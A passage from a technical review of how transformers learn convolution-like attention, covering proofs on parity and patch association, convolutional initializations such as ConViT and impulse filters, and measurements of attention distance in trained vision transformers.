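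Supervised fine-tuning compares the generated bits with the correct chain for the input. While the network's first-round bits are still wrong, the correct answers for the second round don't match the bits it has to work with. The network therefore learns one round per step, so eight relevant bits take three steps. This difference comes from the feedback, not from reinforcement learning itself. Supervised training also needs only one step if it supplies the correct earlier bits at every round.

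A reward for the final answer alone gives almost no information about the target. Lyu and colleagues proved that if the target is a parity chosen at random from all $2^T$, the part of the gradient that depends on the target shrinks exponentially with T.

The intermediate feedback is therefore the most important assumption. It replaces a search among 10¹⁶ sets with searches among pairs, 79,800 of them in the first round for T = 400. But whoever provides this feedback must already know which bits are relevant. The proof also needs exact averages. At n = 400 the gradient for an irrelevant bit is 199 times smaller than for a relevant one, and noise in a finite sample could easily reverse the smaller gradient's sign.

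### Learning from a teacher

Convolution appears explicitly in a proof by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*. They train a one-layer transformer to reproduce the outputs of another model, the teacher. For each token i, the teacher averages the g tokens in a group G(i), multiplies the result by a matrix V and applies a simple activation σ:

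$$y_i = \sigma\Big(V\,\frac{1}{g}\sum_{j\in G(i)} x_j\Big).$$

One such teacher is a convolutional layer with average pooling, which replaces several neighbouring outputs with their mean. Each token is a patch of the image, and the kernel covers one patch. The rows of V are the kernels, and the groups are the sets of patches whose outputs the pooling step averages. The student must learn the kernels in its value matrix and the pooling groups in its attention.

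This task is much easier than learning a convolution that crosses token boundaries. All tokens in a group share the matrix V, so a single head with equal weights is enough, instead of one head for each offset. The class also includes teachers that average a fixed selection of tokens, and layers that average over a token's neighbours in a graph.

The student's attention depends only on position, and its position vectors are perpendicular to one another. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and uses the exact average loss. Under these conditions, the value matrix stays a multiple of V, and the attention scores take only two values, one for tokens in the same group and one for all others. The problem then reduces to tracking three numbers.

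Zhang and colleagues proved that the value matrix converges to V and the attention weights converge to the teacher's. After n steps with learning rate η, the excess error of a student with N tokens is of order

$$\frac{g\,N^4}{\eta\, n}.$$

A matching lower bound proves that the error cannot fall faster in this setting. The attention scores grow only logarithmically with the number of steps, so the weights on the wrong tokens shrink slowly. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the required steps by 16 at a fixed learning rate. The largest learning rate the theorem allows also falls as the number of tokens grows, so at that maximum rate the factor is about 90.

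Since the student recovers the teacher's weights, it also imitates the teacher on other kinds of input. The theorem covers any distribution of tokens with bounded average squared size.

Restricting attention to depend only on position makes little difference on these data. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network whose attention scores could also depend on content, the additional weights barely changed, as expected with random inputs, because a token's content carries no information about its group.

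Another test of the theory used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The teacher was the first layer of a small convolutional network with 16 kernels of size 3×3, which divides each image into 81 patches and pools them in groups of nine. The student's value matrix reached a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the kernels, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Its attention recovered the pooling groups except at the edges of the image, where most patches are blank.

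### How gradient descent groups patches

This kind of teacher provides a lot of information about the groups, because each token has its own target and tokens in the same group have the same target apart from noise. In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) studied a harder case, in which each image has only one label, 1 or −1. They wanted to explain why vision transformers trained on photographs learn similar position vectors for neighbouring patches.

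The artificial images have N patches, divided into groups of equal size. A fixed vector w represents a useful feature, such as a dog's nose. In one randomly chosen group, every patch contains w if the label is 1 and −w if the label is −1. Each patch in the other groups contains w or −w at random with a small probability, and otherwise contains neither. All patches also contain noise perpendicular to w.

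For example, suppose there are nine groups of four patches. Count each w as 1 and each −w as −1, and let the group totals be 4, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1, −2 and −2. The label is 1 because the first group is all w and no other group is all w or all −w. The totals add up to −1, so a model that only adds up the patches gets the label wrong. Cubing the totals before adding them gives 47, which has the right sign. Jelassi and colleagues proved that any model that applies a function to one weighted sum of the patches is wrong on at least an eighth of the images. A network therefore needs to combine related patches first.

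Their simplified vision transformer has one head with purely positional attention. Its output is

$$F(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\Big(N\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\; v\cdot X_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = z^p + \nu z,$$

where $X_j$ is patch j, p is an odd number of at least 3, and ν is small. The vector v must learn the feature w, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ must learn which patches to combine. If every patch attends evenly to its own group, the network does what the example requires.

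Other attention patterns work equally well. If the patches of group A attend to group B and those of group B attend to group A, the output stays the same, because the network adds up the results for all patches. Jelassi and colleagues proved that there is a one-layer transformer that is almost always right even though, for every patch, the most similar position vectors all belong to other groups. Low error on new images therefore does not by itself imply that attention has found the groups.

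Jelassi and colleagues proved that after enough steps of gradient descent, each patch's highest attention scores go to exactly the patches in its own group, which they call patch association. The network also classifies almost all new images correctly.

The proof starts with exact averages over all images. By symmetry, the attention scores then take only three values: one for a patch with itself, one for a patch with others in its group, and one for a patch with those outside its group. Training has three phases. In the first, v grows in the direction of w while attention hardly changes, so the network behaves like a model that adds up all patches. Such a model cannot reduce the error much further. In the second phase, attention begins to change, and the scores within groups grow much faster than those between groups. In the third, once attention favours the right groups, v grows again and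 the error falls towards zero.

Gradient descent favors a patch's own group because each patch starts with a higher score for itself than for any other patch. Jelassi and colleagues justify this starting point by assuming that the scores are products of random position vectors, since such a vector has a much larger product with itself than with others. The higher self-score means that the result for each patch contains slightly more of that patch's own content. Adding patches from the same group increases the result most, because they tend to agree with that content. If all scores started out equal, every patch would get the same average, and the exact gradient would not favor any group.

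A second theorem covers training on a finite number of examples, polynomial in the patch size, starting from small random values for v and for the attention scores between different patches. It still assumes that training adjusts the attention scores directly rather than the position vectors behind them, that each patch's score with itself stays fixed, and that attention depends only on position, not content. Jelassi and colleagues tested this last restriction on ImageNet, where a small ViT with purely positional attention reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary version.

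Learning the groups also helps with later tasks. Suppose a second dataset has the same groups but a different feature. If the network keeps its attention weights and retrains only v, the number of examples it needs grows like a power of log N. Jelassi and colleagues proved that any method without knowledge of the groups needs a number of examples that grows like a power of N.

### Why patch association is not convolution

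The definition of patch association allows any division of the patches into groups of equal size, so the patches in a group can be scattered across the image. To demonstrate this, Jelassi and colleagues cut the images in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, into squares and rearranged the squares the same way in every image. When the squares were small, two convolutional networks lost much of their accuracy, while the ViT was as accurate as before.

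The ViT's accuracy follows from its design, because rearranging the patches only renumbers them for a network without built-in knowledge of the layout. The position vectors are more informative. After training, patches with similar vectors were far apart in the rearranged images but neighbours in the original ones, so the network had learned from the data which patches belong together.

A convolution requires more than learning these groups, which is closer to learning where to pool. Its windows overlap, but each patch belongs to only one group. It also applies a different matrix at each offset, while the network in the proof treats all patches in a group alike. The XOR proof does show two heads specialising in different positions, but those positions are the same for every output, whereas the positions a convolution reads shift with the output.

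Even patch association depends on the data. In another experiment, Jelassi and colleagues used patches of Gaussian noise, labeled by a small convolutional network. A one-layer ViT reached a low test error, but the similarities between its position vectors looked random and did not match the convolutional pattern. Zhang and colleagues also used Gaussian inputs, and their student did recover the groups, but it had a separate target for every token. They also examined the attention weights, while Jelassi and colleagues compared the position vectors, which the query and key matrices of an ordinary ViT can still transform. The noise experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the pattern was present in the attention itself.

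### From constructions to numbers of examples

Each of these proofs concerns a narrow class of tasks. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* instead starts with a large family of programs, written in a language called C-RASP, that theorists know how to translate into transformer weights. The programs count earlier tokens, compare the counts and combine the results. One such program recognises correctly balanced brackets.

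As in Kövér and colleagues' Bayesian argument, the learner draws random weights until they fit every training example, here with Q allowed values for each weight. Suppose a small transformer computes the program. A larger one computes it too if M of its weights have particular values, which set up a copy of the small network and shield it from interference, whatever the other weights are. A random draw therefore succeeds with probability at least $Q^{-M}$. A general theorem about this kind of learner then guarantees an error below ε with probability 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

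$$\frac{M\ln Q + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a fixed program and a network with L layers of width D, M grows in proportion to LD, while the total number of weights grows like LD². The bound is therefore better than one that counts all the weights, but it is still large. For the bracket program, with seven layers of width 64 and 256 possible values for each weight, M is at least 43,000, and the bound requires about 24 million examples for an error of 1%.

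This result depends on the existence of the small network and on the random search. The guarantee on the expected number of draws in the example is no better than about $256^{43{,}000}$, so nobody could run this learner. The paper relates the random search to actual training through earlier work that attributes generalization mainly to how much of the weight space good solutions fill, but it contains no experiments and no proof about gradient descent.

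### Longer inputs

The C-RASP bound applies to new strings from the training distribution. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) asked when a model that is accurate on short sequences is also accurate on longer ones. In their data, k tokens determine the answer and the rest are random. Their idealised attention scores every set of k tokens, applies a softmax to the scores, and uses the results as weights to average the values it assigns to the sets. With k = 1, this is an ordinary attention head with a fixed query.

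The theorem assumes that k stays the same at every length. Scores may depend only on the contents and relative positions of the tokens, and sets that span more than a fixed distance receive no attention. The relevant tokens must also be comparably likely to appear anywhere in the sequence. Together, these assumptions ensure that any set of tokens that can receive attention in a long sequence could have occurred in a training sequence.

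Suppose also that some model in the class has an error of at most δ at every length. Golowich and colleagues proved that the model with the lowest exact average error on training lengths up to N then has an error at length N′ of at most δ times a polynomial in N and N′. If the relevant tokens lie in a randomly placed window, this factor is N²N′³. For N = 50 and N′ = 500 it is about 3 × 10¹¹, so the guarantee is useful only if δ is practically zero. They did not try to optimise the bound. They also showed that length generalization can fail if any one of the main assumptions is dropped.

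The theorem takes the best model in the class, so it doesn't establish that gradient descent would find it. The limit on distance is also unrealistic for many tasks. When a model has to reverse a sequence, for instance, the first input token determines the last output token. A technique called position coupling gives such pairs the same position number, so they count as close together. Golowich and colleagues proved that an idealised version of position coupling removes the need for the limit, but someone has to know which tokens correspond to use it.

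They also trained ordinary transformers on a version of sparse parity in which a marker comes before every bit, and the relevant bits are those that follow one of several special markers. Training sequences had 20 to 50 tokens. Networks trained with at most eight relevant bits were almost perfectly accurate on sequences of up to 500 tokens. Across their synthetic tasks, networks generalized better to longer sequences when fewer tokens were relevant.

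Several features of the set-up help the network. Training skipped position numbers at random, so the network had already encountered the numbers it would need for longer sequences. The markers identify the relevant bits, so the network doesn't have to search for them. Some training sequences had only one relevant bit, whose value determined the answer. Edelman and colleagues' parity task has neither markers nor such easy cases, and training on it failed beyond 50 bits.

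## What changes when attention starts out as a convolution

Researchers can also study training by keeping the architecture fixed and changing only the starting weights. Two networks with the same architecture can represent the same functions, so if one start leads to a better result, the difference comes from training. The construction for convolutions gives explicit attention weights, so researchers can start a transformer as a convolutional network and observe how it trains.

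### A trained convolution as the starting point

Li and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. They enlarged the images to 224×224 pixels, cut them into 16×16 patches and used a six-layer transformer. Each attention layer had trainable relative position biases and nine full-width heads, as their proof requires.

The researchers trained the model in two phases of 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. In the first phase, a convolutional layer replaced each attention layer. The researchers then used their construction to turn the trained convolutions into attention weights, kept the other weights, and continued training on the same images. For comparison, they also trained the attention version from random weights and the convolutional version without converting it, each for 400 epochs.

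| Training | Test accuracy | Training time relative to ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from random weights | 69.83% | 1.48 |
| 3×3 convolution only | 76.07% | 0.45 |
| 5×5 convolution only | 76.12% | 0.49 |
| 3×3 convolution, then attention | 76.72% | 0.96 |
| 5×5 convolution, then attention | 78.74% | 0.98 |

The networks in the first and last rows have the same architecture, so 400 epochs of training from random weights failed to find weights that are 8.9 points more accurate. Even the purely convolutional network, which can represent far fewer functions, did 6.3 points better than attention trained from random weights.

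The convolutional start also made training less dependent on a warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually. Transformers usually need one. From random weights, the network took nearly 80 epochs without a warm-up to reach the validation loss it otherwise reached in 20. From the convolutional start, it reached 78.90% without a warm-up and 78.74% with one.

However, the model starts with much more than the form of a convolution. Its kernels, feedforward networks and classifier had already trained on the same images for 200 epochs. The 3×3 and 5×5 kernels both reach only adjacent patches and so lead to the same initial attention patterns, but their final accuracies differ by two points, which suggests that the learned weights matter. Some of this difference may be chance, since each accuracy is a single figure.

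It is also unclear why the second phase added 2.6 points to the accuracy of the 5×5 convolution. Li and colleagues credit the flexibility of attention. But the network could also have improved by independently changing the 256 copies of each kernel weight in the output matrix, even if every head had stayed fixed on its original patch.

### Convolutional form without trained kernels

In *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers*, Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024) kept the structure of a convolution but not its learned weights. They used impulse filters, kernels with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which shift the image. Each head starts with a random shift within a 3×3 or 5×5 window.

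Their transformer has ordinary attention with sinusoidal absolute encodings, so the query and key matrices have to produce the shifts. They trained these matrices by gradient descent, using only the position vectors as input and no images, until each head's attention matched its shift. This takes about five seconds. The architecture doesn't change, and all other weights start at random.

Random shifts can be enough because the channels of a network are redundant. Suppose the D channels of the input are all combinations of only k independent ones. If every shift in a K×K window acts on enough channels, the linear layer that follows can combine the shifted channels into any K×K kernel. This requires

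$$D \ge kK^2.$$

Zheng and colleagues tested the argument on ConvMixer, a convolutional network that works on patches. With 256 channels and 3×3 kernels, it reached 91.76% accuracy on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 with trained kernels, 90.72% with fixed random kernels and 90.68% with fixed impulse filters. Kernels that only average their window, which cannot be combined into other kernels, reached 81.70%. With 8×8 kernels, which leave only four channels per offset, the gap between trained kernels and impulse filters grew from 1.1 to 4.5 points.

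They then compared five ways of initializing ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Two draw random weights from standard distributions. Mimetic initialization imitates weight patterns found in trained transformers, in which tokens attend strongly to themselves. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Starting weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, truncated normal | 88.63% | 66.50% | 93.20% | 73.42% |
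| Random, Kaiming uniform | 86.36% | 63.50% | 94.51% | 74.11% |
| Mimetic | 91.16% | 70.40% | 97.53% | 74.34% |
| Impulse, 3×3 | 91.62% | 68.81% | 97.21% | 74.24% |
| Impulse, 5×5 | 90.67% | 70.46% | 97.23% | 74.40% |

Impulse filters gained two to four points over the truncated normal start on the small datasets and up to one point on ImageNet. They gained only 0.1 to 0.3 points over the other random start on ImageNet. The choice of random distribution therefore mattered about as much as convolutional structure on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images.

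ViT-Tiny has three heads, so each layer covers at most three of the nine offsets in a 3×3 window. In a larger model with six heads, the 3×3 impulse initialization raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 66.81% to 75.97%. This gain is about as large as the one Li and colleagues found, although the initialization contains nothing learned from images. The two experiments used different models and training procedures, but the result shows that convolutional form alone can substantially improve accuracy on a small dataset.

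In a successor paper, *Structured Initialization for Vision Transformers* (2025), Zheng, Li and colleagues computed the starting matrices directly instead of searching for them. They report clear gains on six small and medium-sized datasets and about the same accuracy on ImageNet as with standard initialization.

Better training reduces the benefit of the impulse start. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) compared the random and impulse starts again, using heavy data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and three runs per setting. The impulse start gained 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the average gain was 0.04 points, far smaller than the variation between runs.

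Initial weights that don't resemble a convolution can also help. *Procedural Core* (2026) takes its initial weights from a small recurrent model trained on artificially generated data, and reports a gain of 2.2 points for ViT-Base on ImageNet. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) chooses weights for their numerical stability, and in five vision transformers these weights outperformed both the default and mimetic initialization. An improvement over random weights is therefore weak evidence that the network needed convolution in particular.

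### A gate between position and content

The network in *ConViT* also starts as a random convolution, but its attention layers are different. In the first ten of its twelve layers, each head computes one set of attention weights from content and another from position, and mixes them:

$$a_{t,u} = (1-g)\,a^{\text{content}}_{t,u} + g\,a^{\text{position}}_{t,u}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda}}.$$

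The gate g depends on a trainable number λ, which starts at 1 and gives the positional part 73% of the weight. The positional part starts with the quadratic scores from Cordonnier and colleagues' construction, applied to the grid of patches.

The researchers trained a small ConViT and DeiT-small on random subsets of ImageNet, using more epochs for smaller subsets so that every run processed the same total number of images.

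| Share of ImageNet | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 34.8% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 74.6% | 79.9% |
| ConViT-small | 47.8% | 59.6% | 73.7% | 78.2% | 81.4% |
| Gain in points | 13.0 | 11.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The gain shrinks steadily as the amount of training data grows. Only part of the gain comes from the convolutional initialization, because ConViT-small also has nine heads instead of six, about a fifth more weights, and gated layers that change the architecture.

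A further experiment separates these effects in networks with the same number of heads. On 10% of ImageNet, ordinary attention reached 47.8% accuracy, gated attention from a random start 56.9%, and gated attention from a convolutional start 59.7%. On all of ImageNet, they reached 79.1%, 81.4% and 82.2%. The convolutional start therefore added 2.8 points on the smaller dataset and 0.8 on the full one, while most of the improvement came from using gated attention.

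These layers keep some convolutional structure even with a random start. The positional part of each head has only three trainable numbers, so it can only favour or avoid the area around a single point. This restriction builds locality into the architecture, which may explain why gated attention does so well from random weights.

The researchers also froze the attention in the first ten layers and trained the rest of the network. The frozen network with a convolutional start reached 78.6% accuracy on the full dataset, half a point below ordinary trainable attention, and beat it by 6.5 points on 10% of the data. With a random start, freezing attention reduced accuracy to 73.7% on the full dataset and 44.8% on 10% of the data. As with ConvMixer, an untrained spatial pattern works well if it is convolutional.

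*Transformed CNNs* uses the same gated layers and, like Li and colleagues, starts from trained convolutions, but it does so on ImageNet. The researchers converted the 3×3 convolutions in the last stage of ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, into gated attention with nine heads. Fifty more epochs at a higher image resolution raised the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet from 78.8% to 81.0%. The same extra training without attention reached 80.4%, so attention contributed 0.6 points of the 2.2-point gain. In larger ResNets it contributed 0.3 to 0.5 points.

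They also varied when they converted the network during 400 epochs of training. A network with attention from the beginning reached 79.95%. Converting after 100 epochs gave 80.44%, after 200 epochs 80.28%, and after 300 epochs 79.28%. A network that stayed convolutional reached 79.04%. An early convolutional phase thus helped by about half a point, far less than in Li and colleagues' experiment. ImageNet has about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-100, and here even the network with attention from the beginning kept convolutions in its earlier stages.

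### What remains of the convolution after training

Many heads that start as convolutions stop acting as convolutions during training. In ConViT-small, the average gate, which sets how much a head relies on position rather than content, fell in all ten gated layers. It reached zero in layers 6 to 10, but some heads in the first five layers continued to rely on position. The mean attention distance grew in every gated layer but ended lower than in a DeiT trained from random weights, so the network kept some of its initial locality.

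By the end of training, content mattered more than position. When the researchers forced all ten gated layers of the smallest ConViT to use only content, its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 46.8%, and when they forced the layers to use only position, it fell to 1.3%. When they restricted just the first three layers, accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases.

The gate seems to help heads leave the convolutional pattern. In another run, the researchers removed it and added the position and content scores before a single softmax, as most relative encodings do. The model with the convolutional start beat DeiT early on but later fell behind, because its heads continued to ignore content. Position scores large enough to isolate one patch can outweigh any difference in content.

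Li and colleagues also add the two kinds of score before the softmax, and their network did improve after the conversion. Their dataset was much smaller, so attention to content may have been less useful, or the gain may have come from the output matrices.

In one converted ResNet with four gated layers, the first layer became even more positional on average, while most heads in the other three shifted to attending by content. In every layer, the head that started out attending to its own pixel stayed convolutional.

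On a small dataset, training attention away from a convolutional start can lower accuracy. In *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers*, Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024) trained an altered transformer, whose attention does not depend on content, on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. When attention started as impulse filters, the network reached 77.81% with attention frozen and 74.95% with attention trained. When attention started out random, training it helped, and accuracy was 73.04% rather than 61.76%.

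Whether the initial pattern survives also depends on which weights produce it. Ma and colleagues compared setting the pattern through the query and key matrices with setting it through a trainable mask, which has a separate number $m_{t,u}$ for each pair of tokens. The mask adds the logarithm of $1/(1+e^{-m_{t,u}})$ to that pair's attention score. If $m_{t,u}$ starts at $c$ for allowed pairs and $-c$ for all others, the mask multiplies the weight of an allowed pair by $e^c$ relative to the rest.

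On logical tasks, the patterns set through queries and keys had changed greatly by the tenth epoch, while the masks stayed close to their initial values. The query and key matrices also process content, so anything they learn about content can disturb the pattern. The mask does not depend on content, and its gradients are very small when the pattern is strong.

With masks that start as impulse filters, ViT-Tiny reached 82.06% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.62% when the query and key matrices produced the same pattern and 77.26% from a random start. The mask adds trainable weights, so this comparison does not test the initialization alone. Changing c is a cleaner test because the architecture stays the same. On ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 84.10% at c = 1 to 85.83% at c = 10. As with Li and colleagues' biases, isolating one token among 196 takes a strength of about 10.

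A second clean comparison changed only the starting values of ordinary relative position biases. The impulse start raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 86.23% to 86.53%. This difference is larger than the variation across three runs, but it is only 0.3 points.

The start can have a much larger effect when the training data leave the answer open. In one logical task, the network has to compute the parity of two bits written as 1 and −1, which is their product $x_1x_2$. The training data exclude every string in which both bits are −1. On all the remaining strings,

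$$x_1x_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1,$$

so a simple sum fits the data as well as the product does. On the excluded strings, the sum gives −3 instead of 1. Ordinary transformers got all of these strings wrong, and so did transformers whose query and key matrices started with the right attention pattern.

With a mask, the result depended on c, the strength of the initial pattern. At c = 5 the network got every excluded string wrong, and at c = 20 it got every one right. The mask already encodes which bits are relevant, so the network did not have to discover them. But the architecture and data were the same in both cases, so c alone determined which of the two functions the network learned.

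### Short convolutions in language models

Some recent language models have convolutions added to the transformer itself. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) introduced Canon layers, which mix each token with the three before it. Their usual form is a convolution with a kernel of size 4 and a residual connection:

$$y_t = x_t + w_0 \odot x_t + w_1 \odot x_{t-1} + w_2 \odot x_{t-2} + w_3 \odot x_{t-3}.$$

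Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each channel has its own four weights. The argument for these layers is that without them, attention has to move all information between tokens, even between neighbours. Comparing a token with its entire context uses more computation than is needed to copy something from the previous token.

The sequel, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), reports that this kind of mixing is among the most important components of an architecture. Canon layers can go in four places within a transformer block, and in a preliminary implementation each added at most a few percent to the time of a training step.

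Attention can in principle express much of this convolution, and four full-width heads with suitable positional scores could reproduce all of it. The improvement from Canon layers therefore does not imply that transformers without them cannot mix neighbouring tokens.

It also doesn't prove that the problem lies entirely in training, because a transformer with Canon layers can represent functions that the same transformer without them may not be able to represent at the same depth. A Canon layer has a separate kernel for every channel, whereas all channels in an attention head share one set of attention weights. With heads of the usual size, each head carries only a fraction of the channels, so a single attention layer cannot reproduce most such convolutions.

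Canon layers improve performance considerably even when their weights are random and fixed, so learned kernels can't explain the gain. They also don't explain the good results of ConvMixer with random kernels or ConViT with frozen attention. The benefit must come from having local mixing at all. Local mixing could help because attention no longer has to learn it, because it frees heads for other work, or because the network can compute more in each layer. Initializing some heads of an otherwise unchanged language model as shifts by one, two and three tokens would help distinguish the first explanation from the other two.

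## What attention heads and layers in trained vision transformers look like

Most vision transformers start from random weights, so any head that acts like a convolution learned to do so during training. Researchers have looked for such heads in the attention weights of trained networks and have compared the outputs of attention layers with those of convolutional layers.

### What a convolutional attention layer would look like

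To match the construction for convolutions, each head would have to put nearly all its attention on one offset, which must be the same at every position away from the border and must not depend on the image's content. To act as a K×K kernel, the heads of one layer would also have to cover a whole neighbourhood between them, so most of their offsets must differ from zero. A head with an offset of zero makes each patch attend to itself, which is a 1×1 convolution and moves no information between patches.

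The heads don't have to be sharp. In an appendix, Cordonnier and colleagues replace single-pixel attention with a weaker condition, under which fixed weighted sums of the heads' attention patterns must isolate each position in the window. For example, three heads could divide their attention over the offsets −1, 0 and 1 in the proportions (½, ½, 0), (0, ½, ½) and (½, 0, ½). Since

$$(½, ½, 0) - (0, ½, ½) + (½, 0, ½) = (1, 0, 0),$$

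the layer can still recover the left-hand neighbour on its own. Blurred heads can therefore form a convolution if their patterns are fixed and differ enough from one another.

### Attention layers trained on CIFAR-10

Cordonnier and colleagues trained networks with six attention layers on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. Each layer had nine heads, to match the nine positions in a 3×3 kernel. They merged every 2×2 block of pixels into one token, so each image became a 16×16 grid of tokens. They compared three versions with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network.

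| Network | Test accuracy | Weights | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.8% | 11.2 million | 1.1 billion |
| Attention, quadratic encoding | 93.8% | 12.1 million | 6.2 billion |
| Attention, learned encoding | 91.8% | 12.3 million | 6.2 billion |
| Attention, learned encoding and content | 87.1% | 29.5 million | 15 billion |

The quadratic version uses the scores from their proof, so each head's attention forms a bump with a trainable centre and width. The centres start at random positions near the query, the token whose output the layer is computing, with about half of them inside the 3×3 window. After training, the heads of each layer formed a grid around the query. The grid was tight in the first two layers, while many centres in the later layers lay further away. With sixteen heads per layer instead of nine, the heads again did not overlap.

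The design of this network restricts every head to a fixed attention pattern that doesn't depend on content. Training only determined the position and width of each bump. The grids are evidence that separate offsets are useful, but not that attention becomes convolutional when the design allows other patterns.

Even in this network, a full set of nine offsets was unnecessary. Cordonnier and colleagues trained a variant whose bumps could also stretch and tilt, and it reached 93.4% accuracy. After training, some of its heads attended to very thin stripes or evenly to the whole image. The researchers removed 15 such heads out of 54, which left fewer than nine in each of the first five layers. Those layers could no longer express every 3×3 convolution, but accuracy returned to 93.4% after a few more epochs of training.

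The learned encoding allows more freedom than the quadratic one because it gives every row offset and every column offset its own trainable vector. Its scores ignore content, and each is the sum of a row term and a column term, so the attention weights are the product of a row pattern and a column pattern. A head can therefore attend to a single token, a whole row or two distant columns. In the first two layers, and partly in the third, some heads learned to attend to individual tokens near the query. Other heads learned horizontally symmetric patterns or attended over long distances. The local heads are better evidence of learned locality than the quadratic grids, because nothing in the learned encoding favours nearby tokens.

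The last version also uses content to compute attention scores, as an ordinary transformer does. Cordonnier and colleagues averaged its attention over 100 test images and found that some heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to distinct tokens at a fixed offset from the query. These patterns moved with the query. Other heads' attention depended on the image's content.

A sharp peak in a head's average attention across images implies that the head mostly ignores content. For example, if a head gives one offset an average weight of 0.9, it must give that offset more than half its attention on at least 80% of the images. A blurred average, however, could hide changes from one image to the next.

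Adding content-based attention reduced accuracy by 4.7 points, although the larger network can represent the smaller one by making its queries constant and ignoring the content of the keys. Cordonnier and colleagues suspect that the extra weights made training harder, but test accuracy alone can't distinguish this from overfitting.

Cordonnier and colleagues write in their abstract that attention layers can perform convolution and "often learn to do so in practice". This is partly true by design for the position-only networks. The claim holds for some heads in two of the six layers of the only network with ordinary attention scores, and that network was the least accurate of the three. Their conclusion is more careful and describes a combination of local heads and global attention based on content.

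### How far heads attend

Maps of single heads are hard to compare across large models, so many researchers reduce each head to one number. The mean attention distance of head h is

$$D_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{u} a^h_{t,u}\,\|p_t - p_u\|,$$

averaged over many images, where $p_t$ is the position of patch t in the image. A small value means that the head attends locally. The direction is lost, so a head that always attends to the right-hand neighbour has the same distance as one that divides its attention among the neighbours on all four sides. A head that picks a different neighbour in each image also has the same distance. A low value is therefore necessary for a small convolution kernel but far from sufficient.

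In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured this distance on 5,000 images for several sizes of ViT trained on JFT-300M, a dataset of about 300 million images. In the two lowest layers, some heads attended locally and others across the whole image. In the two highest layers, all heads attended globally. A convolutional network has no counterpart to the global heads in the lowest layers, because its first kernels cover only a few pixels.

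In the two larger models, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, local heads depended on the amount of training data. (The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.) When these models trained only on ImageNet, the far smaller dataset, their lowest layers did not learn to attend locally, and their accuracy was much lower. ViT-B/32, a smaller model with larger patches, learned local heads from ImageNet alone and was about as accurate with either dataset. The amount of data a model needs to learn local attention therefore seems to depend on its size, its patch size, or both.

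Raghu and colleagues think these results suggest that local information in early layers is important for accuracy. But too little data could cause both problems separately. The experiments with convolutional starting weights are better evidence for this, because they changed the attention and kept the data fixed.

The amount of training data affected the higher layers most. Raghu and colleagues compared models trained on parts of JFT-300M with a model trained on all of it. With 3% of the images, the lower layers produced outputs very similar to those of the model trained on the full dataset. The higher layers became this similar only with much more data, especially in the larger model. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers. For the larger models, classifiers on the middle layers were about 30 percentage points more accurate when the model had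 been pre-trained on JFT-300M than when it had been trained on ImageNet alone.

The order of local and global processing also depends on the training task. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues compared six ViT-Base models with 16-pixel patches. One learned from class labels, and another, CLIP, learned from image captions. DINO and MoCo learned to match altered views of the same image, and MAE and BEiT learned to fill in missing parts of images.

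In all six models, the first layers contained more global heads, and the average distance fell around layers 3 to 6. This pattern differs from a convolutional network's steady progression from local to global, and Walmer and colleagues note that it also contrasts with the findings of Raghu and colleagues. In the later layers, the distance rose again in four models but stayed lower in MAE and BEiT, which have to reconstruct details everywhere in the image.

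In the later layers of the label-trained model and CLIP, the attention maps became sparse patterns with no apparent spatial meaning, repeated across heads and layers. Heads with these patterns count as global because their attention distances are long, but they may not be combining distant parts of the scene.

### Comparing the outputs of layers

Attention distances describe where a layer gets its information. Raghu and colleagues compared layers' outputs using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same images as similar. Comparing outputs neuron by neuron would not work because neurons in different networks don't correspond to one another and layers can differ in width.

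Feed the same m images to both layers, and collect the outputs in matrices X and Y with one row per image. The m×m matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ contain the similarity of every pair of images according to each layer. Centering them, by subtracting row and column means, gives K′ and L′. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between these two matrices, read as long vectors:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K'_{ij}L'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K'^2_{ij}}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L'^2_{ij}}}.$$

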